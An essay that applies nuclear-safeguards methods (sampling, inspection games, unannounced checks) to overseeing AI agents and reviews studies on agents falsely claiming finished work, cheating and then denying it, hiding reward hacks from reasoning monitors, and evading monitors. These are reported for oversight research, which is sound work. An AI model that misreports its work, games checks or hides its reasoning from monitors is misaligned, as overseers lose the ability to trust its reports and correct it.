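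Evidence of secret facilities comes partly from visits under the protocol and from information that analysts collect at headquarters. Suppose one country reports selling 100 tonnes of uranium to another that has declared receiving only 80. The accounts at each of the buyer's plants may balance perfectly, but analysts would find the missing 20 tonnes by comparing the two countries' records.

By mid-2025 the agency had used its latest version of this method for 45 states. It says the results are consistent and reproducible, which matters because the approach allows it to inspect some states less than others. But consistent results can still be wrong, and no one can calculate the chance of finding a secret plant without knowing how many there are or where they might be. Lyman notes that the agency's head of safeguards had conceded that even the Additional Protocol could not guarantee the discovery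 of all undeclared activities. He also warned against neglecting basic accounting in favour of the broader approach. That seems right, since a state that can take plutonium unnoticed from a declared plant has less need for a secret one.

### When agreement counts as evidence

All these methods compare two sources, such as an operator's figure and an inspector's, or a buyer's record and a seller's.

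1. Agreement between two sources supports a claim only if they would be less likely to agree on it were the claim false.
2. If the claim is false, the sources can agree on it only if both are wrong in the same way.
3. This is unlikely if their errors have different causes and nobody has both the motive and the means to falsify both.
4. It is much more likely if they share a source of error, or if one party that benefits from the claim controls both.

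It follows that agreement between two sources supports a claim only to the extent that their errors and interests are independent.

Suppose 8 kg is missing and two instruments are meant to detect the loss. If they always fail together, like duplicate sensors, the second adds no information. If the thief controls both, they will always show that nothing is missing, so neither reading is evidence. Two sources that share an interest in hiding the loss can be just as uninformative.

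Inspectors sometimes check whether exported AI servers are still where they should be by comparing the serial numbers on the machines with a list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a recent US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly smuggled servers to China and set up non-working replicas for the inspectors, with copies of the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

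If the allegations are true, the numbers on the stickers matched because someone had copied them. They would have matched even with the real servers in China, so the match was no evidence that the servers had stayed. A second list from the same company would not have helped either. A working server is much harder to fake than a sticker, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines work. They also recommend looking for signs of tampering on the labels and verifying the identity of the people who show inspectors around.

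Independent measurements often depend partly on the party being checked. At Rokkasho, the IAEA agreed to share an on-site laboratory with the plant's operator to save money. Lyman objects that this creates opportunities for tampering. If the operator could alter a sample before either side measured it, the two results would agree and both would be wrong. The agency could reduce this risk by guarding its samples and adding some whose contents only it knew. Matching results would then be some evidence that the operator's declaration was accurate, though weaker evidence than if the agency had its own laboratory.

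Sources that depend on the same operator are still worth comparing, because an operator who falsifies one record has to change every other record that refers to the same material, and may miss one.

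## How often someone must look

An overseer must look at the right records to notice a mismatch between them. Looking is expensive when it requires a diver, an inspector or a second robot, and at nuclear sites the law also limits it. According to the IAEA's glossary, the standard safeguards agreement allows a reactor at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the cap is 30 times the square root of the number of kilograms. A plant with 8,000 kg could receive about 2,700 person-days a year, or about seven inspectors every day. A site with 5 kg or less gets at most one routine inspection a year.

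### How many records to check

Suppose a maintenance robot has filed 1,000 reports of closed valves, ten of which are false, and checking a report means sending a person into the building. If the overseer checks 100 reports at random, each false one has a 90% chance of going unchecked. The chance that all ten go unchecked is about 0.9^10, or 35%.

More generally, the overseer checks n records out of N, of which D are false. The chance of missing every false record is exactly

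(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with D factors in all.

The first factor is the chance that the first false record is among the unchecked ones, the second is the chance that the next one is too, and so on. When D is small compared with N, the factors are nearly equal, so the product is close to (1 − n/N)^D. If the overseer will accept a chance β of missing them all, then (1 − n/N)^D = β. Taking the D-th root of both sides and rearranging gives

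n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

For 1,000 records and a 5% chance of missing everything, the results are as follows.

| False records among 1,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 100 | 30 |

The IAEA uses this formula and rounds up. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact method gives the same sample size, or one smaller by up to three, in every case that matters for safeguards. With ten false records in 1,000, the exact sample size is 258.

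Random checks can find repeated cheating after few inspections, but finding a single act takes far more. The number of checks needed depends much more on the proportion of records that are false than on the total number of records. If 1% of a million records are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if only one is false, the overseer needs 950,000 checks for the same chance.

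Inspectors do not know D, so the IAEA calculates it from the amount of missing material it wants to be able to detect. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A thief who wants 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb, could empty four cans, and inspectors would have to check 88 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. The agency's usual targets are 90%, 50% and 20%. If the thief instead took 200 grams from each of 40 cans, twelve checks would be enough, but only with an instrument that can tell when a can is 10% short. The agency therefore divides its sample between quick, rough measurements and a smaller number of precise ones.

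The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every false report they check. If they recognise only half, as they might when tired or hurried, the chance that 259 checks expose at least one of the ten false reports falls from 95% to about 75%.

An overseer can save effort by sorting the records first. If 20 of the 1,000 valves could flood the plant, it makes sense to check all 20 and sample the other 980.

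### The inspection game

So far the number of false records has been treated as fixed, but someone deciding whether to cheat can take the inspection plan into account. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed an arms control problem of this kind. In his problem, an inspector has a few inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, and the other side chooses when, if ever, to break the agreement. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the branch of game theory that grew from such problems.

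The simplest model has one period. An operator can skip a safety test and report having done it. If nobody notices, the operator gains g. If an inspector catches the operator, the operator loses b, compared with having done the test. The inspector looks with probability p.

1. With probability 1 − p nobody looks, and the operator gains g.
2. With probability p an inspector looks, and the operator loses b.
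3. On average, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pb.
4. This equals zero when g = p(g + b), so the rate that removes the incentive is p = g/(g + b).

If g is 1 and b is 9, the rate is 10%. A cheating operator would gain 1 nine times out of ten and lose 9 the other time, and so break even. At any higher rate, the operator would lose on average by cheating. The inspector must randomly choose which tests to inspect, because an operator who knows that every tenth test will be inspected can skip the other nine.

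Publicly committing to an inspection rate helps the inspector. Suppose an inspection costs $1,000 and prevents the $100,000 of damage that an unnoticed skipped test would do. Without a commitment, an inspector facing an honest operator will save money by not inspecting, and the operator will then start to cheat. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, with the operator cheating 1% of the time, so that not inspecting costs the inspector $1,000 on average, the same as inspecting. An inspector who can commit to checking slightly more than 10% of tests will spend little more than $100 per test, and the operator will have no reason to cheat. Avenhaus and colleagues call this "leadership". The commitment is hard to keep because inspections look like a waste of money once everybody complies.

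A fixed budget creates a different problem, because the operator can cheat safely once the inspections run out. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, with g and b as before. The inspector's best plan is to inspect the first period with probability 1/11 and otherwise save the inspection for the second. Even then, the operator can gain 1/11 on average, either by cheating at once or by waiting to see whether the inspector comes. Inspecting each period with an independent 10% probability would leave the operator no gain, because the operator would never know that the inspector had run out. This would use only 0.2 inspections on average, but the inspector would have to be able to pay for a second visit in the rare case that both draws called for one. In longer games, according to von Stengel, an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a random strategy, but only as long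 as inspections remain.

### Why not check only the bad reports?

An overseer with few inspections might inspect only the reports that admit trouble. This works in a well-known case from economics. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied agreements in which only one party knows the outcome unless someone pays to verify it, and used them to help explain why simple debt is so common.

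A lender can make lying unprofitable by auditing only when a borrower reports earnings too low to cover the debt. Suppose the borrower owes 100, and the business could earn anything from 0 to 200. If the borrower pays the 100, the lender does not audit. If the borrower claims to have earned only 60, the lender pays for an audit and takes whatever is there, up to 100. A borrower who earned 150 gains nothing by claiming 60, because the audit would find the rest. A borrower who earned 60 cannot claim 150, because they would then have to pay 100.

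Auditing only bad reports works for loans because a borrower has to back up a good report with money, whereas a robot that reports "valve closed" doesn't have to back it up with anything. If most false reports are favourable, an overseer who follows this rule will miss most of them. The rule also discourages operators from admitting problems, because they can avoid an inspection by hiding them.

Part of the idea is still useful for safety. The overseer can require every favorable report to include evidence that is hard to produce unless the report is true, such as a reading from a flow meter the robot cannot reach. Where that is impossible, the overseer needs to check a random sample of favorable reports. The overseer should visit after an unfavorable report anyway, because something probably needs repair.

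### Finding out in time

An inspection certain to find a violation may still come too late. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, says that an inspector wants to deter illegal activity and, if that fails, to detect it as soon and with as high a probability as possible.

The IAEA's timeliness goals are targets for how quickly it should detect the sudden removal of enough material for a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares these goals with the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else.

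| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals can be longer in states where the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

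Cochran thinks the estimate of 7–10 days for turning metal into bomb parts is reasonable. He calculates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He therefore finds the one-month goal puzzling. If inspectors come on the first of each month and a state takes the metal on 2 March, they won't discover the loss until 1 April, about three weeks after the parts could have been ready. He also says that the agency's limited resources and resistance from member countries keep actual inspections less frequent than the goals require.

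He also objects that even a month is too short for diplomacy, since the agency must report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council. More frequent inspections would not solve this, because a state that needs only ten days can finish before anyone has agreed on a response. Material of this sort needs strong barriers or constant monitoring. For plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the standard agreement allows enough inspection effort for inspectors to be there continuously.

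How often someone must check an AI agent's work depends on how soon its actions become irreversible. A weekly review is frequent enough to catch a misfiled invoice, but a payment to a thief may be impossible to recover within minutes of being sent.

### Arriving without warning

IAEA inspectors usually have to give notice. The standard agreement requires at least 24 hours for routine inspections of sites with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week for other sites, although the IAEA may carry out some routine inspections without notice. A week gives an operator time to hide a shortage. A factory missing ten fuel assemblies could borrow ten from a nearby plant, and inspectors who visited the two in different weeks would count the same assemblies twice.

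One defence is to inspect both plants at the same time. Another is the short-notice random inspection, which the agency developed for fuel factories. The operator sends details of material received, processed and shipped to a secure electronic mailbox, typically every day, without knowing whether an inspection will follow. Each item must then stay at the factory for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive on a random date with little warning and compare some of the items with the declarations. Because the operator had to declare every item before knowing which ones would be checked, inspectors can also draw some conclusions about items that came and went between inspections.

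How long each item stays matters as much as how often inspectors visit. If inspectors make eight visits a year on random dates and each item stays for ten days, a given item has a 20% chance of being there for at least one visit. If it stays for five days, the chance is about 10%. Here too, repeated cheating is easier to find. If the operator falsifies items in ten separate ten-day periods, there is a 92% chance that at least one visit falls in one of them, though the inspectors still have to pick a false item and recognise it.

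Fuel factories in Japan use this method. In *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility*, Kumakura proposed using game theory to adjust it. In *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) wanted to extend it to enrichment plants because they thought the existing methods there needed improvement to give an adequate chance of detecting undeclared production.

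An AI agent should likewise file its report before it can tell whether anyone will check, and the evidence should last long enough for a check to be possible. A random inspection on Friday is of little use if the system deleted Monday's logs on Tuesday. Some proposals for datacenters use this order, with random challenges to records the operator has already committed to.

### Who fears exposure?

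A 10% inspection rate removes the incentive to cheat only for someone who would lose a lot if caught. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary, a term from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert adversary may break any rule but does not want to be caught.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for checking an AI agreement between rival states, relies on the assumption that a covert cheater has to stay hidden every time, so even modest checks are likely to expose repeated cheating. If each act has a 10% chance of being discovered, the chance of getting away with 20 acts is about 12%.

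The draft also explains that deterrence is weaker when cheating can be mistaken for a malfunction. A failed check might mean that a state has cheated, or that a cosmic ray has flipped a bit in a computer's memory. If a guilty state blames a malfunction and is believed half the time, its average loss from discovery falls from 9 to 4.5, and the inspection rate needed to deter it rises from 10% to 18%. The draft therefore proposes that both sides agree in advance on an investigation procedure that will end in a finding of either technical error or malice.

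The cheater in that design is a state, and an AI developer is in a similar position. If exposed, it could lose customers, be fined and damage its reputation, although a company close to bankruptcy has less to lose. It is much less clear what b would be for the AI model itself, and current answers rest more on argument than evidence.

The obvious penalties for a model are retraining, replacement and loss of access to tools. They would deter it only if they would frustrate its aims, and if it expected its overseers to check and took this into account when it acted. If the model is indifferent to what happens after the task, b, its loss if caught, is zero. The formula g/(g + b) then gives 1, so no inspection rate below 100% removes the incentive. A model that makes an honest mistake isn't weighing gains against losses. The threat of being caught is also unlikely to restrain a model that thinks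 it has permission, as Claude Opus 4.7 apparently did when it attacked a real company.

During training, a developer can give b a definite value. Say a false report earns the model 1 point if nobody checks it and loses 9 points if a check exposes it. With checks on 10% of reports, false reports earn nothing on average, as in the inspection game. Training on these scores can change the model's behaviour whether or not the model fears anything. But if the model can tell which tasks will be checked, training will reward honesty on those tasks and false reports on the others. After training, catching a false report usually changes nothing until the developer acts on it.

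Deterring models by threat is also risky, because a model that tries to avoid retraining has a reason to hide its faults, including past ones. It is probably better for the developer to face the consequences when faults are exposed, since the developer can change the model and has more ordinary reasons to care about those consequences.

### Checks that do not deter

The formula g/(g + b) includes what the cheater could gain and lose, but not the harm to anyone else. At a 10% inspection rate, inspectors miss a single violation nine times out of ten. An overseer can tolerate that for a false maintenance entry, but not for the removal of enough plutonium for a bomb or the deletion of a hospital's only patient records. Finding out afterwards would not undo the harm, and even checking 95% of records would miss one such act in 20. For acts like these, the overseer needs limits that prevent them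 or a person who approves each one beforehand.

Sampling is worth doing even where it deters nobody. The IAEA describes the deterrent effect of safeguards as "essentially non-quantifiable". *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) noted that many member states were putting more emphasis on assurance that no diversion had taken place than on deterrence. An overseer can get assurance from a random sample without knowing what would deter the inspected party. If the overseer checks 300 randomly chosen reports from an AI agent and finds none false, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the agent's reports are false.

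If the checks find six false reports, the best estimate of the false-report rate is 2%, and the overseer can look for a common cause. Perhaps all six concern the same type of valve. If the agent does 1,000 jobs a month, correcting a fault that affects 2% of them would prevent about 20 false reports a month, whatever the agent's motives.

These estimates apply only to the version of the agent that the overseer sampled, and only if the agent could not tell which reports someone would check. They also provide little information about rare, deliberate acts. If an agent reports honestly 999 times and falsely once, at a moment it chooses, a random check of 300 of the 1,000 reports has only a 30% chance of including the false one.

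## What AI agents report about their own work

The number of an agent's reports that an overseer has to check depends on how many are false, which several groups of researchers tried to measure in 2026. Most compared the message an agent writes when it finishes a job against a record of what the agent did, or against the result.

### False success, overclaiming and lying

A false success is an agent's claim that a task is done when the state of its environment shows otherwise. Suppose a company's agent has to refund a customer. It sends the request, the payment system returns "accepted", and the agent tells the customer that the refund has gone through. But the request fails overnight and no money moves.

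Now suppose an agent reports that it ran a program's tests and they all passed, when it never ran them. It has overclaimed, meaning it reported work that its own record shows it did not do. This is overclaiming even if the tests would have passed. The first agent did not overclaim, because it did send the request. An overseer can find an overclaim by checking a genuine log of the agent's actions, but to find a false success, the overseer has to check the result, such as the customer's bank account.

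A liar says something it believes is false in order to deceive. A false success can be an honest mistake, like the robot's report about the jammed valve. Overclaiming is harder to excuse because the evidence against the claim is already in the text the agent is using. Even so, a model might write "I reviewed all the files" only because finished reviews usually end that way. Researchers can count false successes and overclaims without determining what the model intended.

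### Reviews that skipped files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review jobs. The models had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of computing infrastructure, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs.

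Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. All the files were available and together fit within the amount of text each model can handle at once. The instructions included a request to describe the scope of the review and put no pressure on the agents to claim success.

To measure coverage, the researchers identified the lines in each file that appeared nowhere else in the material. A program then searched for those lines in everything the agent's tools had returned. A file counted as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines turned up, whether the agent had opened the file or had only searched for a word. Seeing the file's name did not count. This standard is generous because an agent that saw one unique line of a 500-line file got credit for the whole file.

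An AI judge then read what the agent had delivered and the list of touched and untouched files, and decided whether the agent had claimed a complete review, admitted the gap or not mentioned it. The program had already established what the agent had done, so the judge did not have to work that out.

The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. In total, 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it always either admitted the gap or explicitly claimed the review was complete. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in 66%, so an overseer looking only for false statements would have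 missed most of its misleading reports.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each job, to see what the skipped files cost the user.

| Type of review | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, falsely claimed to be complete | 409 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 76.8% |

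Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed defects about 1.8 times as often as reviews that touched every file. The amount agents read mattered most, since they reported 83% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 2% when they had not. The false claim itself did not cause the misses. Reviews that admitted a gap missed defects even more often, partly because many were proof reviews, where defects were hard to spot. However, a user who reads the admission knows that the review needs finishing.

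Based on the same figures, an overseer who had not yet read any reports could expect 32% of the reviews to be complete, meaning that they touched every file. If no complete review wrongly admitted a gap, 988 reports admitted none, and 366 of those (37%) came from complete reviews. A report that admits no gap therefore raises the chance of a complete review only from 32% to 37%, while one that admits a gap lowers it to zero. Complete reviews were also often shallow, since only 19.3% of all runs read every unique line.

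Some agents hand parts of a job to subagents. The main agent then oversees the subagents and depends on their reports about their own work. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate in half of the runs and forbade it in the other half. Delegation led to more complete reviews. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Among the Claude models, this share was higher with delegation than without. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

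These rates do not describe agent work in general. They come from only five jobs, which the researchers deliberately made demanding because simpler material did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers also developed the jobs mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Models that OpenAI and Google have released since, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, might do better. Among the models tested, however, the more capable ones were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

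### Refunds that never happened

A log can show that an agent skipped a file, but not that a refund failed overnight. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with results in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by models from eight families. After each conversation, a program checked whether the company's database matched what the task required, and in 1,730 cases it did not.

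Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Messages with phrases such as "successfully" counted as false successes, those with phrases such as "I cannot" as honest failures, and those with both or neither as ambiguous. A manual check of 200 messages agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks.

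These figures are shares of the failed conversations, but an overseer reading a success message wants to know how likely it is to be false. Most conversations succeeded. If all of those also ended with a success message, about 12% of success messages were false in the airline and retail tasks, and about 0.4% in telecom.

The telecom result is interesting because the simulated customer could check the agent's work. The customer could see the system's state and act on it, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent could change the records. A customer whose phone still has no signal can tell that the problem isn't solved, so a second party with access might discourage false reports or correct the agent before it makes one.

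But the 3% comes from a single type of task, with only 15 false successes. Agents also failed less often in telecom, in 11% of conversations compared with 22% in each of the other two domains, and the failures may have been of a different kind. Advani treats the effect of a second party as a hypothesis. A better test would give the same agents the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can check the system and once without.

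Advani found the pattern again in a set of older models working with apps for email, shopping and payments. The agent recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody had to interpret its wording. It recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failures with a recorded status. That figure leaves out two of the four agent designs, which recorded "success" every time they finished, and thousands of runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. Agents that made false claims had typically looked up a lot of information without changing any of it. If an agent claims to have paid someone, a log with no payment in it is enough to refute the claim.

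### Who can spot a false success?

Many companies ask a second AI model to read an agent's transcript and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service conversations. He scored each judge by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification, which the agent had not seen. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as a sign that the work was done.

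Advani trained much simpler classifiers that did better than the AI judges, scoring about 0.83 on tasks they had not been trained on. These classifiers use only the words and word pairs in the text, weighted by how often each had appeared in earlier false successes. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer leading models, so newer judges may have narrowed the gap.

A classifier that scores 0.83 can help staff choose which conversations to check, but it is not good enough to decide which ones are false successes. One classifier caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, and half of its flags were false alarms. In 1,000 conversations with 70 false successes, staff would read 100 conversations, find about 50 false successes and miss about 20. Results on new work may be worse, because 72% seems too high for a classifier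 that scores 0.83 and probably comes from an easier test. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the best one scored only 0.69.

The classifiers detect habits of wording, not whether a refund arrived. If training changed those habits, a model could go undetected without becoming more honest. Advani recommends comparing the agent's claim directly with the state of the environment when the stakes are high.

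### What developers complain about

Experiments don't establish how much inaccurate self-reporting matters in ordinary use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents. They used an AI model to find episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as an agent announcing success too early, which is roughly one such episode for every six sessions.

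This count includes only the false reports that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. It omits cases where the developer believed the false report or fixed the problem without complaining. The sessions also came from developers whose logs were public, who may work differently from others. The study is therefore good evidence that inaccurate reports are a common nuisance, but it does not establish what proportion of reports are false.

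Tang and colleagues also found that complaints became less frequent overall, while a growing share of them concerned inaccurate self-reporting. That share could grow without agents misreporting more often. If complaints per thousand sessions fell from 100 to 60, and those about false reports fell from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20% to 25%. In that case, agents would be improving at their work faster than at describing it accurately.

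### Teaching a model to admit failure

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training leads models to overstate what they have done. During training, a person or program grades the model's work, and the model becomes more likely to do whatever earned good grades. A grader who sees only the final report can't tell a complete review from a false claim of one, so both get the same grade. An honest report of an incomplete review may get a lower one. Training on such grades discourages models from admitting that work is incomplete, even if nobody intends this. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

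OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this work, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The rate might have been even higher without the training, but a model may learn to say that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

OpenAI has also tried training models to write "confessions". After its answer, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. The trainers grade this account only for honesty, and it doesn't affect the grade for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for reporting that it took a shortcut.

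A grader can reward honesty only if it knows what really happened. Developers can arrange this for some tasks, for example by planting a tempting shortcut and recording whether the model takes it. Where the grader can be fooled, the model could learn to confess only what the grader is likely to find. A confession also can't reveal a mistake that the model hasn't noticed, as with the robot and its jammed valve.

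The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) is based on interviews with 25 experts. It includes confessions among several ways of training models to be more forthcoming, most of them at an early stage. Many of the experts thought that with enough effort such training could become a central part of oversight. They disagreed about whether a model that is honest in training will stay honest in real use.

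Tests suggest that leading models are still far from reporting reliably on their own work. AISI looked for cheating by five models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI regards its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cheating. Denying cheating when asked directly looks more like lying than writing an overconfident summary does, though a model might also deny it because it considered its method legitimate.

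### Written reasoning as a self-report

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is a second kind of self-report. It often includes things that the final message leaves out, such as a plan to skip a failing test. An AI agent that monitors another typically reviews both the other agent's actions and its chain of thought, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

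One reason to trust a model's written reasoning more than its summary is that the model can't solve a hard enough problem without writing down some of the steps. Similarly, a person multiplying two five-digit numbers on paper has to write down intermediate results, which anyone can follow. But a model can still leave out anything it doesn't need to write down, such as why it skipped a file.

An agent's reasoning can also be wrong in the same way as its final report. In Advani's customer-service conversations, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had been trained to reason at length, had the highest share of false successes, at 79% of its failures. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. Mistaken reasoning also misled the monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

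How much an agent's reasoning helps monitors seems to depend on the model. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that access to the reasoning greatly improved monitoring of one model but made much less difference with another. For the second model, METR had only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out the useful parts. The monitors also often caught that model without seeing any reasoning.

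*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. Even if a model writes down exactly what it plans to do, the monitor might miss it.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A reward hack is a forbidden shortcut that lets a model earn a good score without doing the task properly. If a model's written reasoning mentions one, an obvious response is to penalise the model during training. Google did this by accident when a penalty meant for reward hacks also applied to the reasoning.

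Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives estimates from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

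If the 26% rise reflects the number of reward hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned reward hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the view that the penalty caused the drop, although the runs were small.

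Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other causes that researchers have proposed. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that grades only the answer can still change the reasoning.

### Solving harder problems without writing anything down

In its May report, the UK institute called the chain of thought the most informative signal monitors currently have. It also found more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Some would come from deliberate choices, such as building models that reason entirely in their internal state, but others from ordinary improvements in what models can do.

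Some of this had happened by December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One test used mathematics problems that the model had to solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. The argument about intermediate steps applies less as models become able to do more without writing.

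AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had reported little such control in any of the leading models it tested, and described this as reassuring. The AISI tests do not show how often models leave things out when nobody has told them to.

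OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined what makes models harder to monitor through their reasoning. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training also reason better silently, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which graders reward good work, can increase a model's control over what it writes, and so can training on text that other models generated. Because these are all ordinary ways of improving models, OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

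OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are indirect. A model that could leave its reasoning unwritten may still write it out. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the link between control over the reasoning and how much a monitor could learn from it varied by task. So the December results don't show that reading the reasoning has stopped working, and the institute still considers it useful.

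The overseer's main alternative is to watch what the agent does. According to the May report, this is a minimum level of oversight that works best where harmful actions are easy to recognize, and it is not enough alone. In AISI's simulated tests, recent models also got past an action-only monitor more often than earlier models did. Overseers could also use evidence from a model's internal activations, but in the report's assessment those methods are too immature to make up for the loss.

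### Why read self-reports at all?

Agents' reports are useful even to an overseer who can't rely on them, because a specific description makes the work much quicker to check. An agent can describe a day's work in a few seconds at almost no cost. If it reports that it raised a retry limit from three to five in a particular file, a reviewer can confirm this in under a minute. Without the report, the reviewer might have to compare every file with its earlier version and guess what each change was for. After an incident, the agent's written reasoning may be the only record of why it did what it did.

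Specific claims are also easier to refute. "I reviewed the code" is too vague to test, but if an agent has to list every file it read, a program can compare the list with the log. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage this way, without relying on anyone's judgment. An operator could run the same check on every job and send back any review with files missing. The check is better at catching skipped work than careless work, because an agent could still open every file and ignore the contents.

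The most useful part of an agent's report is any admission of a gap in its work. In the review experiment, every admitted gap was real, and the reviews that admitted one had missed about three-quarters of the planted defects. An overseer with time to redo 152 of the 1,140 reviews could hardly have chosen better than the 152 that admitted a gap, but 622 misleading reports would have remained.

An overseer who uses an agent's reports to choose which jobs to check gives the agent some control over the checks. The agent could admit to small problems in some jobs to draw attention away from serious faults in others. The overseer can limit this by reserving some checks for jobs chosen at random. With 100 checks a month, for example, 70 might go to jobs where the agent reported trouble and 30 to a random sample of the rest. If serious faults are nearly as common in the random sample as in the reported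 jobs, the reports are not helping, and the overseer should stop using them to choose what to check.

Reports can also persuade people who should be checking them. A confident ending misled Advani's AI judges, and it probably has some effect on tired human reviewers too. Reviewers can reduce this risk by deciding what to check before they read the report, and by looking at the result first where that is easy. For example, a developer who runs the tests before reading the agent's summary will not be tempted to skip them.

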